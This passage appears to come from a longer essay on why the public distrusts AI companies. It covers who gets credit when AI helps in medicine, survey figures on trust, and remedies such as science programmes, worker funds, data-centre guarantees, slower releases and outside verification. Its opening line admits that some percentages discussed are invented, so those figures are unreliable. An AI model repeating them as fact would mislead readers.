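These percentages are invented, and there seems to be no good survey of whom people credit. There are still reasons to expect some imbalance. Employers often have a reason to mention AI when they cut jobs, but a doctor with good news has little reason to explain which software read the scan.

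Patients may even prefer that doctors get the credit when AI helps with their care. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey in which 60% of American adults were uncomfortable with the use of AI for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. About half expected AI to worsen the relationship between patients and doctors, and most wanted a human to check what AI does. That is a sensible safeguard, but it also means that a doctor will usually deliver the diagnosis and get the thanks. If a hospital tried to share the credit by telling patients "AI found this", it might worry some of them.

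The vaccines suggest that companies get credit when people know their names. In the March 2021 survey, Pfizer was nine points more popular than the industry as a whole, and Moderna was four points more popular. People got a card that recorded which vaccine they had received. Patients who take a drug designed with AI get no such record of which model helped to design it, and they may never have heard of the company that used the model. A success for Insilico Medicine could make people more hopeful about AI without making them trust OpenAI.

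Even if the public gave AI developers full credit for a benefit, that might restore only some of the lost trust. A cure would show that a company is competent, but it would be weaker evidence that the company cares about the public or tells the truth. Patients who are grateful for a drug can still be furious about its price.

### What developers and others are trying

Any attempt to rebuild trust starts from a low base. Gallup found in June 2026 that a fifth of Americans had high confidence in large technology companies and another 38% had "some". People in that middle group are probably the easiest to win over. No published study seems to have measured trust in an AI company before and after any of the following remedies.

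| Remedy | Explanation of distrust it mainly answers | What people have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI for science | Harms came before benefits | Scientific results, but not their effect on trust |
| A fund for displaced workers | Early harms and unequal gains | Nothing on trust |
| Payments and guarantees to data-centre towns | Power and unequal gains | Local votes and cancelled projects |
| Slower releases | Early harms, and warnings that companies don't act on | Nothing on trust |
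| Outside verification | Power, and doubts about honesty | Whether people say they want it |

Anthropic's science programme gives researchers free use of its models, with a focus on biology. It is the most direct answer to the complaint that the benefits haven't come. But it also has the attribution problem, because if a university laboratory finds a treatment with Claude's help, the university will announce it and probably get the credit.

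A fund of about $500 million would give $5,000 each to 100,000 displaced workers, or $50,000 each to 10,000. A worker could pay for a year of retraining with $50,000, but $5,000 would cover a couple of months' rent. The fund would equal one four-thousandth of the $2 trillion that backers expected Anthropic to be worth on the stock market, so critics of unequal gains may consider it too small.

Such a fund could also miss the people with the best-documented losses. Payroll records mostly show companies hiring fewer young workers rather than laying people off, and a graduate who was never hired can't easily prove that AI was the reason. The Swing riots suggest that the availability of other work nearby matters a great deal, so the fund might do more good by paying employers to take on trainees than by sending cheques.

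Developers can offer a data-centre town money, or they can guarantee that it won't bear certain costs, for example by paying for grid improvements. Guarantees seem more promising, because a promise that bills won't rise removes a harm, while a large payment can look like an attempt to buy consent. Neither gives residents a say, and voters in Janesville insisted on having one despite the developer's offer to clean up the old factory site. Votes like this show whether people accept a project, but a town could accept a good deal from a company it doesn't trust.

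Amodei called for a slowdown in September. Slower releases would give schools and employers time to adjust, and would answer critics who ask why executives keep building something they say might kill everyone. But they would shorten the wait between harms and benefits only if they delayed the harms more. If a harm would arrive in 2027 and a cure in 2035, delaying both by a year would still leave eight years between them. Holding back a companion chatbot while medical research continues would shorten the wait.

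Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, replied to Amodei's post that the only way forward is AI that is widely available, according to The Next Web. His proposal addresses concentrated power, but wide access to free chatbots hasn't ended it. To change that, people would need models they can run and modify themselves, which would also make a harmful model much harder to withdraw.

Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) argues that the AI industry needs transparency and accountability to keep the public's trust. It compares AI with cars, television and the internet, whose promoters first advertised the benefits and later faced demands for rules as problems built up. It also notes that Altman asked Congress for regulation in 2023, then said in May 2025 that it was unnecessary. People who noticed that change have good reason to want someone outside OpenAI to check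 its claims.

Verification could help under all three explanations of distrust. An independent body could confirm that a benefit is real, judge whether a frightening forecast has any basis, and limit what a powerful company can hide. British respondents in the earlier research on GM crops said that labelling, consultation and liability were important for trust, but this doesn't show that they would trust more once such rules existed.

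People also have to trust the verifier. In Morning Consult's May survey, Americans trusted the federal government even less than AI companies to use AI responsibly. Government approval might therefore reassure fewer people than its supporters hope, and an auditor paid by the companies would have an obvious conflict of interest.
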